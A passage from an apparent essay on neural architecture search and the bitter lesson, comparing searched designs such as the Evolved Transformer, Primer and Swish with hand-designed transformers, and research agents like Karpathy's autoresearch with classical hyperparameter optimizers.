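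A single value of $r$ is also too optimistic when the final model is much larger than the test, because architectures can improve at different rates. Suppose design 1 has a loss lower than design 2 by a fraction $d$ in a test with computation $C_0$, but its exponent $a_1$ is smaller than $a_2$. Their losses become equal when

$$\frac{C^*}{C_0} = (1-d)^{-1/(a_2 - a_1)}$$

Suppose design 1 has a 2 percent lower loss than design 2 in a small test, but loss falls as computation to the power of −0.045 for design 1 and −0.05 for design 2. Design 1 then loses its lead once the computation is 57 times that of the test, and at 10,000 times its loss is 2.6 percent higher. A search that tests every design at that one small size would choose design 1. Testing more candidates at that size would not reveal the mistake, and could make it worse by finding designs that suit small models particularly well.

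### Tay and colleagues' comparison of ten architectures

The best direct evidence on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022). They trained more than 100 models of about ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights, for about 524,000 steps on the same collection of English web text. They measured the loss on this text, then trained the models further on 17 language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of difficult reading and reasoning tests.

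The Evolved Transformer was among the ten, so the experiment shows how one architecture found by search performed as it was scaled up. In the table, lower loss and higher SuperGLUE scores are better. Tay and colleagues could not match the models' sizes exactly, so the sizes given are approximate. The largest Evolved Transformer, for example, had fewer weights than the plain Transformer but took 12 percent more computation to run.

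| Size | Weights, plain and evolved | Loss, plain | Loss, evolved | SuperGLUE, plain | SuperGLUE, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 and 19 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 and 79 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 and 218 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million and 1.0 billion | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 and 2.2 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

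The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the plain transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes and worse at the other three. Its search had tested networks of about 64 million weights, close to the small size, where the two designs were nearly equal. At the largest size, its loss was 4 percent higher than the plain transformer's, which is more than twice what the best of 10,000 candidates could gain in the worked example. But its lead at the two smallest sizes was only 0.2 and 0.9 points on one benchmark, and the plain transformer did better at every size on a reading-comprehension test. So the table is better evidence that the searched design did worse at larger sizes than that it was clearly better at any size.

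The other architectures varied much more. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's results to measure how fast its loss improved with computation. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, followed by several close relatives. The Evolved Transformer's slope was 0.44, and the slope for Performer, which approximates self-attention to save computation, was only 0.25. MLP-Mixer, which replaces self-attention with a simpler way of mixing words, scored 58.1 on SuperGLUE at the base size but 47.8 at the large size.

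Rankings did not always change with size. A transformer with a more elaborate output layer, a mixture of softmaxes, had a lower loss than the plain one at all five sizes, though the largest version took 75 percent more computation to run. Tay and colleagues found that designs close to the standard transformer tended to scale like it, and that designs that changed its attention mechanism were risky. They suggest this risk might explain why most leading language models at the time had fairly plain architectures. This pattern is a problem for architecture search, because small tests were most reliable for the changes that made the least difference.

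These results also cast doubt on the estimate of how much training compute the search saved for Meena. The largest Evolved Transformer in the comparison was nearly as big as Meena, and it was worse than a plain transformer rather than 25 percent more efficient. If the same was true of Meena, $g$ was zero or negative and the search saved no compute. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Tay and colleagues trained on a different task and with a different overall layout. They also used the same basic training recipe for every architecture, and a recipe developed for the plain transformer may have favored it.

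### Newer evidence on small and large models

Recent experiments confirm that rankings can change even between models fairly close in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) looks at how many times a model should see the same data, which is a training choice rather than an architectural one. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions beat 24 for a model with 35 million weights, but 24 were clearly better for a model with 80 million. The ranking reverses when moving to the larger model shifts the difference in performance against the small model's winner by more than its original lead. Measuring the small model more precisely gives a better estimate of that lead, but no information about the shift.

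Candidates with similar scores are the hardest to rank using small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses "decision accuracy" to mean how well the ranking of small models predicts the ranking of large ones, and proposes that it falls when scores are close together or evaluations are noisy. A successful search creates the first condition, since its best few candidates have almost the same score.

Allen-Zhu found that medium-sized tests can miss a real improvement. He studied Canon layers, a simple addition that mixes each token (a word or piece of a word) with the three before it. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for academic research, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. He then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one to two trillion tokens of better data. In every setting, the worst transformer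 with Canon layers had a higher average benchmark score than the best one without them. At 8 billion weights, models with Canon layers needed about 28 percent less training data to reach a given score on a test of general knowledge.

Much smaller tests had predicted this benefit. Allen-Zhu had earlier trained models with under 100 million weights on artificial tasks that each isolated one skill, such as retrieving a fact in several steps. Each run took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation of a realistic test, but these runs revealed differences that the realistic tests had hidden. So a proxy does not have to resemble the final use if it measures the right thing. This is encouraging for automated search, although Allen-Zhu was evaluating his own method on a few designs, and a search would need the tests to work for thousands of unfamiliar ones. The tests also depended on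 a researcher's judgment about which skills matter, so a search that used them would perhaps have less knowledge built into its search space, but it would have more built into its evaluation.

The size of a benefit can change with scale even when the ranking does not. For a model that uses gated linear attention, an alternative to ordinary self-attention that takes less computation, the data saved by Canon layers fell from 62 percent at 1.3 billion weights to 40 percent at 3 billion and 24 percent at 8 billion. Anyone who used the smallest model to calculate whether a search would save more computation than it used would have overestimated $g$ for the largest by a factor of more than two.

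A single score can also hide a serious weakness. With Canon layers, two of the lower-compute architectures beat the transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks at every size. But when Allen-Zhu placed 500 tokens of unrelated text between a fact and a question about it, the lower-compute architectures answered correctly only 72 to 98 percent of the time, while the transformers did so at least 99.5 percent of the time. An outer loop that selected designs only by benchmark average would have chosen the wrong one for any use that depends on retrieving facts from a document.

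One remedy is to test each candidate at several sizes and extrapolate, which takes more computation per candidate and some skill in choosing the sizes. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in eight AI agents by having them predict the results of large experiments from smaller ones. When the agents received all the smaller results, the typical agent explained 72 to 75 percent of the variation in the large experiments. When they had to choose which results to buy, at prices that usually reflected the computation involved, this fell to between 24 and 57 percent.

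The agents tended to buy cheap experiments, and formulas that agree on small models can differ widely on large ones. Runs in which an agent bought everything did about as well as those with free data, so Meng and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the choice of experiments. The best agent typically spent only 4 percent of the full price, so spending little was not always a mistake. But when the researchers fixed the formula and chose experiments by simple rules, sampling across the whole price range in each group worked better than buying the cheapest experiments in each.

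## What architecture search won and what it lost to

The claim that architecture search lost to hand-designed networks rests mostly on language models, since networks found by search held the records on image benchmarks for a while. The best case to examine is the Evolved Transformer of 2019, whose search started from the best human design of the day and so only had to improve on it.

### The search for a better transformer

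So and colleagues adapted the NASNet search space to represent the transformer exactly. Each candidate had six blocks in its encoder, the half of the network that reads the original sentence, and eight in its decoder, which writes the translation. The space contained about 7 × 10^115 architectures before the researchers added a few restrictions. They ran an evolutionary search with a population of 100 candidates and seeded the first population with the transformer.

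Each candidate had to learn to translate English into German, because the researchers could not find a cheaper test that predicted the results well enough. Fully training a transformer on this task took ten hours on one TPU chip, so they evaluated candidates in stages:

1. The first 5,000 candidates each trained for 60,000 steps. The average score of the population at that point became the first hurdle.
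2. The next 5,000 also trained for 60,000 steps, and those that beat the hurdle trained for another 60,000. The average score of the longest-trained members of the population became the second hurdle.
3. Among the last 5,000, those that beat both hurdles trained for a further 120,000 steps.

More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps, while training every candidate for the full 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion.

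Smaller searches of 6,000 candidates show roughly how much the human-designed starting point contributed. Searches seeded with the transformer reached an average perplexity of 4.50, better than the transformer's own 4.75. Searches that began with random architectures reached 5.23, which is worse than the transformer.

The winning network kept the upper part of each transformer block almost unchanged and added wide convolutions in parallel branches below it. The same pattern appeared separately in the encoder and the decoder. In *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, So (2019) took this as a sign that the structure was useful. The table compares the two designs on English-to-German translation. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones, and higher is better.

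| Weights in the transformer | BLEU, transformer | BLEU, Evolved Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 46 million | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61 million | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 125 million | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210 million | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The gain was largest in the smallest model and had shrunk to 0.2 points in the largest. So and colleagues thought overfitting might be the reason, and found that making both large networks deeper instead of wider brought the gain back to 0.3. Their best version scored 29.8 against the previous record of 29.7, which gave search a narrow lead over hand design in translation in 2019. Search soon became much cheaper too. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a search that cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the original, and whose network did slightly better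 in three out of four runs.

### How the design fared elsewhere

The Evolved Transformer lost its lead when other researchers reimplemented it. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, all trained with the same settings. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly higher loss than the plain transformer on web text (1.863 compared with 1.838) and almost the same translation score (26.58 compared with 26.62). It scored two points higher on SuperGLUE but was much worse at summarizing news articles. It also needed 11 percent less arithmetic per training step but completed 12 percent fewer steps per second, perhaps because its branches used the hardware less efficiently.

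Using the same settings for every design could have put the Evolved Transformer at a disadvantage. David So and colleagues had given it a different learning-rate schedule from the transformer because each trained best with its own. Fedus and colleagues tried extra tuning on only one design, the Universal Transformer. Of 25 new configurations, 2 improved it, and it still did worse than the plain transformer. They concluded that changes to the transformer often don't carry over to other code and tasks. Most of the changes that did help either were small, such as a new activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the researchers used for the tests.

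People designed nearly all of these changes. The Evolved Transformer therefore lost to one particular human design, and most of the researchers who tried to improve that design by hand also failed to beat it.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer modifications against a modern baseline in models with 1.2 billion weights. It compared differences in average score on 12 benchmarks with the variation between three runs of the baseline. After correction for the 19 comparisons, only two modifications were significantly better. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, raised the average score by 0.9 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and a training recipe chosen for the baseline may have favored it, but the low success rate matches the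 earlier study.

### Primer and its baseline

The Google search that produced *Primer* left many more choices to computation. Its programs had to build self-attention from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Seventy-eight percent of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers again had to start from copies of the transformer, and evolution then tested about 25,000 variations.

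Two changes account for most of the improvement. One squares the output of ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$ that the original transformer applies inside its feed-forward layers. The other adds a small convolution inside self-attention, which mixes information about each token with that of the two before it. The convolution resembles the Canon layers that Allen-Zhu later found to help at 8 billion weights. The researchers had to pick out the useful changes themselves, because the evolved program also contained some that hurt, some that helped only small models and some that did nothing, such as multiplying a value by −1.12.

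Primer's well-known 4.2x speedup is measured against the original design of T5, an earlier Google language model. By the time Primer appeared, people had improved the transformer by hand, with gated activations and a simpler form of normalization. The table shows the TPU-hours each design needed to reach two levels of perplexity, at about 540 million weights.

| Perplexity | Original design | Improved by hand | Primer |
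|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

At the first level, the hand-made improvements had already achieved most of the saving, and Primer reduced the remaining computation by 17 percent. At the second level, Primer halved the remaining computation. The earlier estimate, that the search would recover its own computation after Primer replaced about 1,500 TPU-days of training, assumed a 4.2-fold saving. Compared with the improved transformer, Primer would have to replace between 2,300 and 6,600 TPU-days.

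Primer still looks like a success, though a smaller one. At 1.9 billion weights, it matched a fairly plain transformer using a third of the training computation. On a different task, filling in missing words, it only matched the hand-improved version. Zhao and colleagues later found that squared ReLU scored half a point higher than the gated activation in their baseline, but the difference was no longer significant after their correction.

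### Swish and the gated activations

Search has had its most visible influence on language models through a single activation function. An activation function is the nonlinear step between a network's layers. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidates from a unit that applies one simple function to each of two copies of the input and then combines the results. They tested small search spaces exhaustively and used a controller like Zoph and Le's for larger ones, with up to about 10^12 candidates. Each candidate was scored by training a small image network for 10,000 steps. The best result was

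$$\text{Swish}_\beta(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ is either fixed or learned. Swish beat ReLU on all nine kinds of model in their comparison. On one large image network, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. For scale, Ramachandran and colleagues point out that a year of human tuning and enlargement had produced that network from its predecessor, with a gain of 1.3 points.

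Language models use Swish inside a gated unit, which multiplies two transformations of the same input. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced these units in 2017, and Noam Shazeer tried different activations in them in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The version with Swish is

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}_1(xW) \otimes xV$$

where $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

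The experiments by Fedus and colleagues help separate Swish's contribution from the gate's. All the models in the table have 223 million weights.

| Activation | Loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 73.8 |
| GELU (designed by hand) | 1.838 | 75.8 |
| Gate with no activation | 1.798 | 75.3 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.792 | 76.0 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 | 76.0 |

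About four-fifths of the reduction in loss from ReLU to SwiGLU comes from the gate alone, which people designed. The rest comes from Swish, which was found by search, but the hand-designed GELU would have done almost as well in its place.

Swish was not entirely new either. With $\beta = 1$, the value used in SwiGLU, it is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge. The search rediscovered a good function and gave people a reason to use it, so the survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) is not quite accurate when it calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search.

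Primer's squared ReLU is a similar case, in which evolutionary search found a simpler version of a unit that people had already designed. A gated unit with ReLU computes $\max(0, xW) \otimes xV$, which equals the square of $\max(0, xW)$ when the two matrices are the same.

### Networks for phones and for limited memory

Architecture search has done better where a network must meet a strict limit on time or memory. Several searches for image networks, including MnasNet and ProxylessNAS, optimized for running time as well as accuracy. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, a blog post that is otherwise pessimistic about the field, cites MobileNet-V3 as a searched design for phones that people used in practice. Search suits phone networks because the final network is small, so the tests don't have to predict performance at a much larger scale. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models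 for small devices, as in *LLMForge* (2026). *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a searched model had a perplexity at least 0.74 lower than all the baselines with 500 million weights.

Another recent approach is to search for a more efficient version of an already trained language model. Gu and colleagues called this "post neural architecture search" in the title of their 2025 paper on Jet-Nemotron. A newer example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which describes a model small enough for a personal computer. NVIDIA started with a model of 120 billion weights whose layers include many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. The search chose how many experts to keep in each of 40 layers and how wide to make them. Even counting only the sizes that appear in the final model, there are about 10^52 possible combinations.

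The search ranks the experts and their internal channels by importance, so that each candidate size keeps the highest-ranked ones. As in DARTS, it then blends the candidates in adjustable proportions. It trains these proportions and the model's weights together by minimizing

$$L_{\text{KD}}(\theta, \psi) + \lambda\, L_{\text{budget}}(\psi)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $\psi$ determines the proportions and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures how far the smaller model's predictions differ from the original's. The second is a penalty that applies if the model is more than 5 percent away from its target size.

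The proportions settled during the first 8 billion tokens, and NVIDIA then trained the chosen architecture on another 112 billion. The whole process took about 8,200 GPU-hours, roughly 1.5 percent of the GPU time of Zoph and Le's search, although today's chips do far more per hour. The resulting model had 74 billion weights, and its average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 54.7. That drop came before further training and before NVIDIA compressed most of the weights to about two bits each.

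This setup avoids two of the problems that held back earlier searches. The original model has already learned most of what it needs, so a candidate doesn't have to train from scratch, and the search works directly at the final size. *Star Elastic* (2026), which introduced the method, goes further and puts several smaller models inside one larger model with a single training run. Search is now regularly used here to adjust sizes within a human design. People still chose the kinds of layer, their number and order, and how many experts process each token.

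### The human knowledge in the transformer

If the transformer owed its success to human knowledge of language, it would be a serious counterexample to the bitter lesson. People did choose all its main parts, including self-attention, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and normalization (which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range). In a 2019 reply to Sutton, cited in Peike Li's *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson*, Shimon Whiteson used the term "Sweet Lesson" for the point that many methods that scale well, including attention, are human inventions.

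The search experiments support Whiteson's point. The searches that produced the Evolved Transformer and Primer both needed the human-designed transformer as a starting point. The transformer's parts are also hard to replace. Zhao and colleagues tested four changes to the residual connections, and three made the model significantly worse. The softmax in self-attention makes the weights on different words add up to one. Replacing it with a function that lacks this property reduced the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 32.2 percent.

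But most of this knowledge is about training deep networks, and very little is about language. Residual connections, for example, became popular in image networks and encode nothing about grammar or meaning. Sutton's examples of built-in knowledge, such as phonemes, describe the problem a system has to solve. Knowing how to make a large network trainable seems closer to the general methods he wanted people to build in. A defender of the lesson can therefore accept that the transformer took a lot of expertise and still deny that it is a counterexample.

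### The assumptions that the transformer dropped

A second view goes further and treats the transformer as a clear case of the bitter lesson, because it assumes less about text than recurrent and convolutional networks do. In self-attention, the network computes three vectors for each word $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for that word is

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}}}\; v_j$$

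where $n$ is the number of words and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The distance between two words does not appear in this formula, so a word can draw on a distant word as easily as on its neighbor. Designers have to add information about word order separately, and the network learns from data how to use it.

The formula also suits parallel hardware. A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, whereas a transformer can compute all $n$ outputs at once during training. It compares every pair of words, so a text of 1,000 words takes a million comparisons in each attention operation. The design therefore uses more computation in exchange for fewer assumptions, which is the trade Sutton recommends. *Rethink the Future of AutoML* similarly argues that simple architectures do well with enough data because they contain less human bias.

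On this view, the Evolved Transformer moved in the wrong direction. Its convolutions reintroduced the assumption that nearby words are related, and their benefit shrank as the models grew. Sutton says built-in knowledge behaves this way, although here an automated search added the assumption because it improved results in tests on small models.

But a network with fewer assumptions does not always perform better. Primer's convolutions and Canon layers also favor nearby words, and both still helped in the largest models their developers tested. Recent models have even returned to processing text in order to save computation. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt has only eight attention layers and 40 Mamba layers, which process text sequentially and keep a memory of fixed size. An assumption that is nearly always correct can apparently remain useful at scale, particularly if it reduces the computation needed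 to run the model.

The transformer also made architecture search harder to justify. *Rethink the Future of AutoML* points out that the transformer's simple layout is mostly fixed, which leaves fewer choices to search over. Testing each candidate also takes more computation, because transformers need so much data. Pretraining a single large vision transformer took hundreds to thousands of TPU-core-days.

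### Human research as a search

A third view is that human design is itself a form of search. Researchers propose changes to existing networks, test them and build on those that work, and Sutton counts the scientific method as a process of this kind. SwiGLU developed this way. Dauphin and colleagues proposed the gate, others supplied candidate activations, Shazeer tried several combinations, and model developers adopted one of the best. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* notes that the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood, so people must have chosen it largely for its results.

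Human researchers test far fewer candidates than an automated search, but their candidates are much better on average. If a fraction $q$ of proposals are real improvements and each test takes computation $c$, finding one improvement takes about $c/q$. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes, and one of them, about 5 percent, passed at both sizes. Primer's search tested 25,000 programs and produced two changes that its developers recommended, a rate of 0.008 percent. At these rates, testing a human proposal could take about 650 times as much computation as testing one of Primer's programs, and the two methods would still be equally efficient.

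That figure is only a rough illustration. The 19 changes had already succeeded in their inventors' experiments, and nobody knows how many other ideas the inventors had discarded. Many of Primer's programs were also intermediate steps toward the final design. Even so, human judgment about what to try next seems to save a great deal of computation.

This view can make the bitter lesson impossible to refute. If every process of trial and selection counts as search, then any successful design counts as a success for search, whether a person or a program produced it. The lesson is about methods that improve as computation grows, and human research only partly fits that description. More computation lets researchers run more and larger tests, but the number of good proposals depends on how many researchers there are and how well they understand the results.

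### The verdict under each reading

The table shows what each view implies for the three readings of the lesson.

| View of the transformer | Historical generalization | Forecast that computation will take over design | Advice to invest in what scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded because of human knowledge | Contradicted only if knowledge about training networks counts | Not yet fulfilled | Little affected |
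| It succeeded by dropping assumptions | Supported | Not yet fulfilled, since people dropped them | Supported |
| People found it through a slow search | Little affected | Partly supported, since search worked but people guided it | Depends on whether computation can speed up that search |

The first two views are compatible, and the evidence supports both. People used their knowledge of training to build a network with fewer built-in assumptions about language, which favors the historical generalization, although some assumptions about nearby words have remained useful. Developers also gained more from training this design at scale than anyone had from searching for a replacement, which favors the advice.

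The forecast does worst, because the main ideas came from people, although automated search contributed a good activation function, some savings in training and efficient ways to shrink networks. The third view is more favorable to the forecast, because it implies that researchers already design networks by a kind of search. For the forecast to come true, a program would have to choose its experiments about as well as researchers do and run more of them as computation grows.

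## Research agents compared with older search methods

Research agents are the most direct attempt so far to build such a program. A research agent is a language model that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Like architecture search, it forms an outer loop around ordinary training, but it differs in what it can change, where its proposals come from, and what it retains from earlier experiments.

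A cell-based search fills in a template that people designed, whereas an agent edits the training program itself. The agent can rewrite the architecture, the optimizer or the training loop, and it can add operations that nobody listed in advance. AutoML-Zero also searched over whole programs, but it had to build them one basic operation at a time, while an agent can write a complete attention layer in one step.

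A research agent's proposals come from a model trained on a large amount of human text and code, including research on neural networks, so its first proposal may already reflect years of published results. In contrast, Zoph and Le's controller started with no preferences, and evolutionary searches change their candidates at random.

Older search methods store what they learn in a controller's weights or in a population of good candidates. A research agent usually keeps its weights fixed and works from the best code so far and a written record of earlier experiments. That record can include error messages and explanations, which a single score leaves out. But the agent has to reinterpret the record at every step.

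### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, drew wide attention with a small system called autoresearch. Its agent can change anything in a 630-line file that defines and trains a small language model, but it may not change the code that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain text.

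Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent saves every change that improves the score, so later experiments build on earlier successes. The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

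Here $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the text, and lower scores are better. Counting bytes instead of tokens lets the agent compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Because training time is fixed, a change that slows training has to make up for the lost steps. The time limit also favors designs that learn quickly in the first five minutes, which may not be the best for a long run.

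Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and its training time fell by 11 percent. The changes therefore helped on at least one model besides the one the agent had used.

Seven hundred five-minute runs take about 58 GPU-hours, slightly more than two days on one GPU, so the reported figures are probably rounded or some runs ended early. If the 11 percent saving holds in later training, the savings would equal the search's computation after about 530 GPU-hours of that training, not counting what the language model used. About 3 percent of the experiments produced a useful change, far above the 0.008 percent for Primer's programs and close to the 5 percent for the published human proposals that Zhao and colleagues tested. However, Zhao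 and colleagues used a much stricter standard, with larger models and a test of statistical significance.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of automated machine learning, or AutoML, the field that includes architecture search. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that architecture search as it existed then was "totally useless by comparison" because the agent can write any code, learns from previous experiments and has internet access.

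The critics are right that evolutionary searches had for years proposed changes, tested them on small models and kept those that improved the score. Karpathy expects large laboratories to have many agents tune small models and to promote the best ideas to larger ones. Chen and colleagues also filtered candidates for the Lion optimizer by moving the best from small models to larger ones. Karpathy is right that the agent has far more freedom than older methods and makes better-informed proposals. But his description of those methods as "totally useless" is hard to defend, given that they produced Primer and networks for phones, and more freedom does not guarantee better results. His experiment did not compare the agent with an older method given the same computation, a weakness it shares with many early papers on architecture search.

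### Nine methods on Karpathy's task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison the same month. It tested nine methods on Karpathy's task, with five-minute experiments on a model of about 50 million weights. Each method had 24 hours of GPU training time and ran with three random seeds.

The four classical methods could change only 14 settings. Software extracted these from the constants in Karpathy's script, and the researchers chose the range for each. Most control training, such as learning rates and batch sizes, but a few are architectural, including the number of layers and the pattern of long-range and short-range attention. The simplest method drew the settings at random. The other three learn from earlier results:

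- TPE, a method from 2011, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common a setting $x$ is in each group, as $\ell(x)$ and $h(x)$, and proposes settings for which $\ell(x)/h(x)$ is high.
- CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell curve in many dimensions, then moves and reshapes the curve toward the candidates that did well.
- SMAC predicts scores with a large collection of decision trees and tests settings that look promising.

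Four methods relied on a language model. One agent edited the code freely, as in autoresearch, and another could only choose values for the 14 settings. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which has a language model predict how well a group of settings will do. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, and further runs used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

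| Method | Best bits per byte, mean and standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56 |
| LLAMBO, as first published, Qwen | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48 |
| Agent editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16 |
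| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36 |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11 |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15 |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17 |

Several of these gaps are smaller than the noise. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. TPE's lead over the Opus 4.6 agent is 0.0002, and its standard error is 0.0019, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. Both beat random search by more than five standard errors. The lead of Centaur with Opus 4.6 over TPE is 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. A single run of CMA-ES reached 0.9741, almost the same as Centaur's average.

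Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free code editing narrows the gap to classical methods but does not close it. That holds for Qwen and Gemini, but Opus 4.6 is better described as tied with the classical methods. They also write that Centaur needs only a model with 0.8 billion weights to outperform every classical method. With that model, Centaur scored 0.9766, so its lead over TPE is again well within the noise.

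A tie still weakens Karpathy's reply. TPE, a simple statistical method that could change only 14 settings, did as well on his own task as an agent that could rewrite the whole script. It had no knowledge of neural networks, although it benefited from the ranges the researchers chose and the constants Karpathy had put in his script. The comparison also favored the agents by leaving out the time the language models took to write their proposals.

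But the test did not cover everything Karpathy claimed for his agent. The language models had no tools or internet access. Ferreira and colleagues did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, and the score improved a good deal between Qwen and Opus 4.6. They also studied only one task, in which five minutes of training may leave little to gain from a new architecture. They report that no method improved meaningfully after about 300 trials.

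Random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement over the starting point, which suggests that a good search strategy mattered more in this space than in the DARTS space. One reason is that more than half of the random candidates ran out of memory. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such settings, but LLAMBO did not. Its two versions failed in 48 and 61 percent of trials, about as often as random search, even though its language model received a full history of the failures. At least for Qwen, a written record was therefore a poor substitute for a statistical model. Code-editing agents with stronger models rarely ran out of memory, but the experiment doesn't show whether they learned to avoid these failures from the record or already knew which designs would fit.

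The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, but it kept testing small variations on Karpathy's settings and hardly improved on them. Its consecutive trials were about a tenth as far apart as those of CMA-ES.

### Agents that use a classical optimizer

Centaur is designed to combine a language model's knowledge with the memory of CMA-ES. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In 30 percent of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the current shape of the bell curve CMA-ES samples from, and the best earlier results, and can replace the proposed settings with its own. It nearly always replaces them, and CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way.

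In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model changed these to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better. It also raised one of the learning rates. The modified configuration got the best score of the run so far.

This example makes the language model look more important than the totals for the same run do. Its 88 trials produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of 7 percent, while the other 187 trials produced 18, a rate of almost 10 percent. The language model might still have helped indirectly, by giving CMA-ES good examples to learn from. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen chose the settings in 80 percent of trials, the score deteriorated to 0.9902, almost back to the starting point. When the smallest model chose them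 in only 10 percent of trials, the score was 0.9744, nearly as good as when Opus 4.6 chose them in 30 percent. These variations had only two runs each.

A more recent system reverses the relationship by making the optimizer a tool of the agent. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao et al., 2026) describes an agent called Sara that works with a Bayesian optimizer. The optimizer fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of each untested candidate, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then proposes candidates that are likely to score well or would be informative to test. Sara can accept, change or ignore a proposal, and can also narrow the search space or redefine the goal during a run.

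Brunzema and colleagues report that Sara does much better than Centaur. Sara matches the best standard optimizers when it has no prior knowledge of the problem, and beats them when it receives relevant knowledge in ordinary language. The agent adds flexibility in both cases. The researchers built the system themselves, and other groups still need to repeat the results. But the results suggest a division of labor in which the optimizer keeps track of the evidence and the agent contributes what people already know.

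### Li's study of 10,469 experiments

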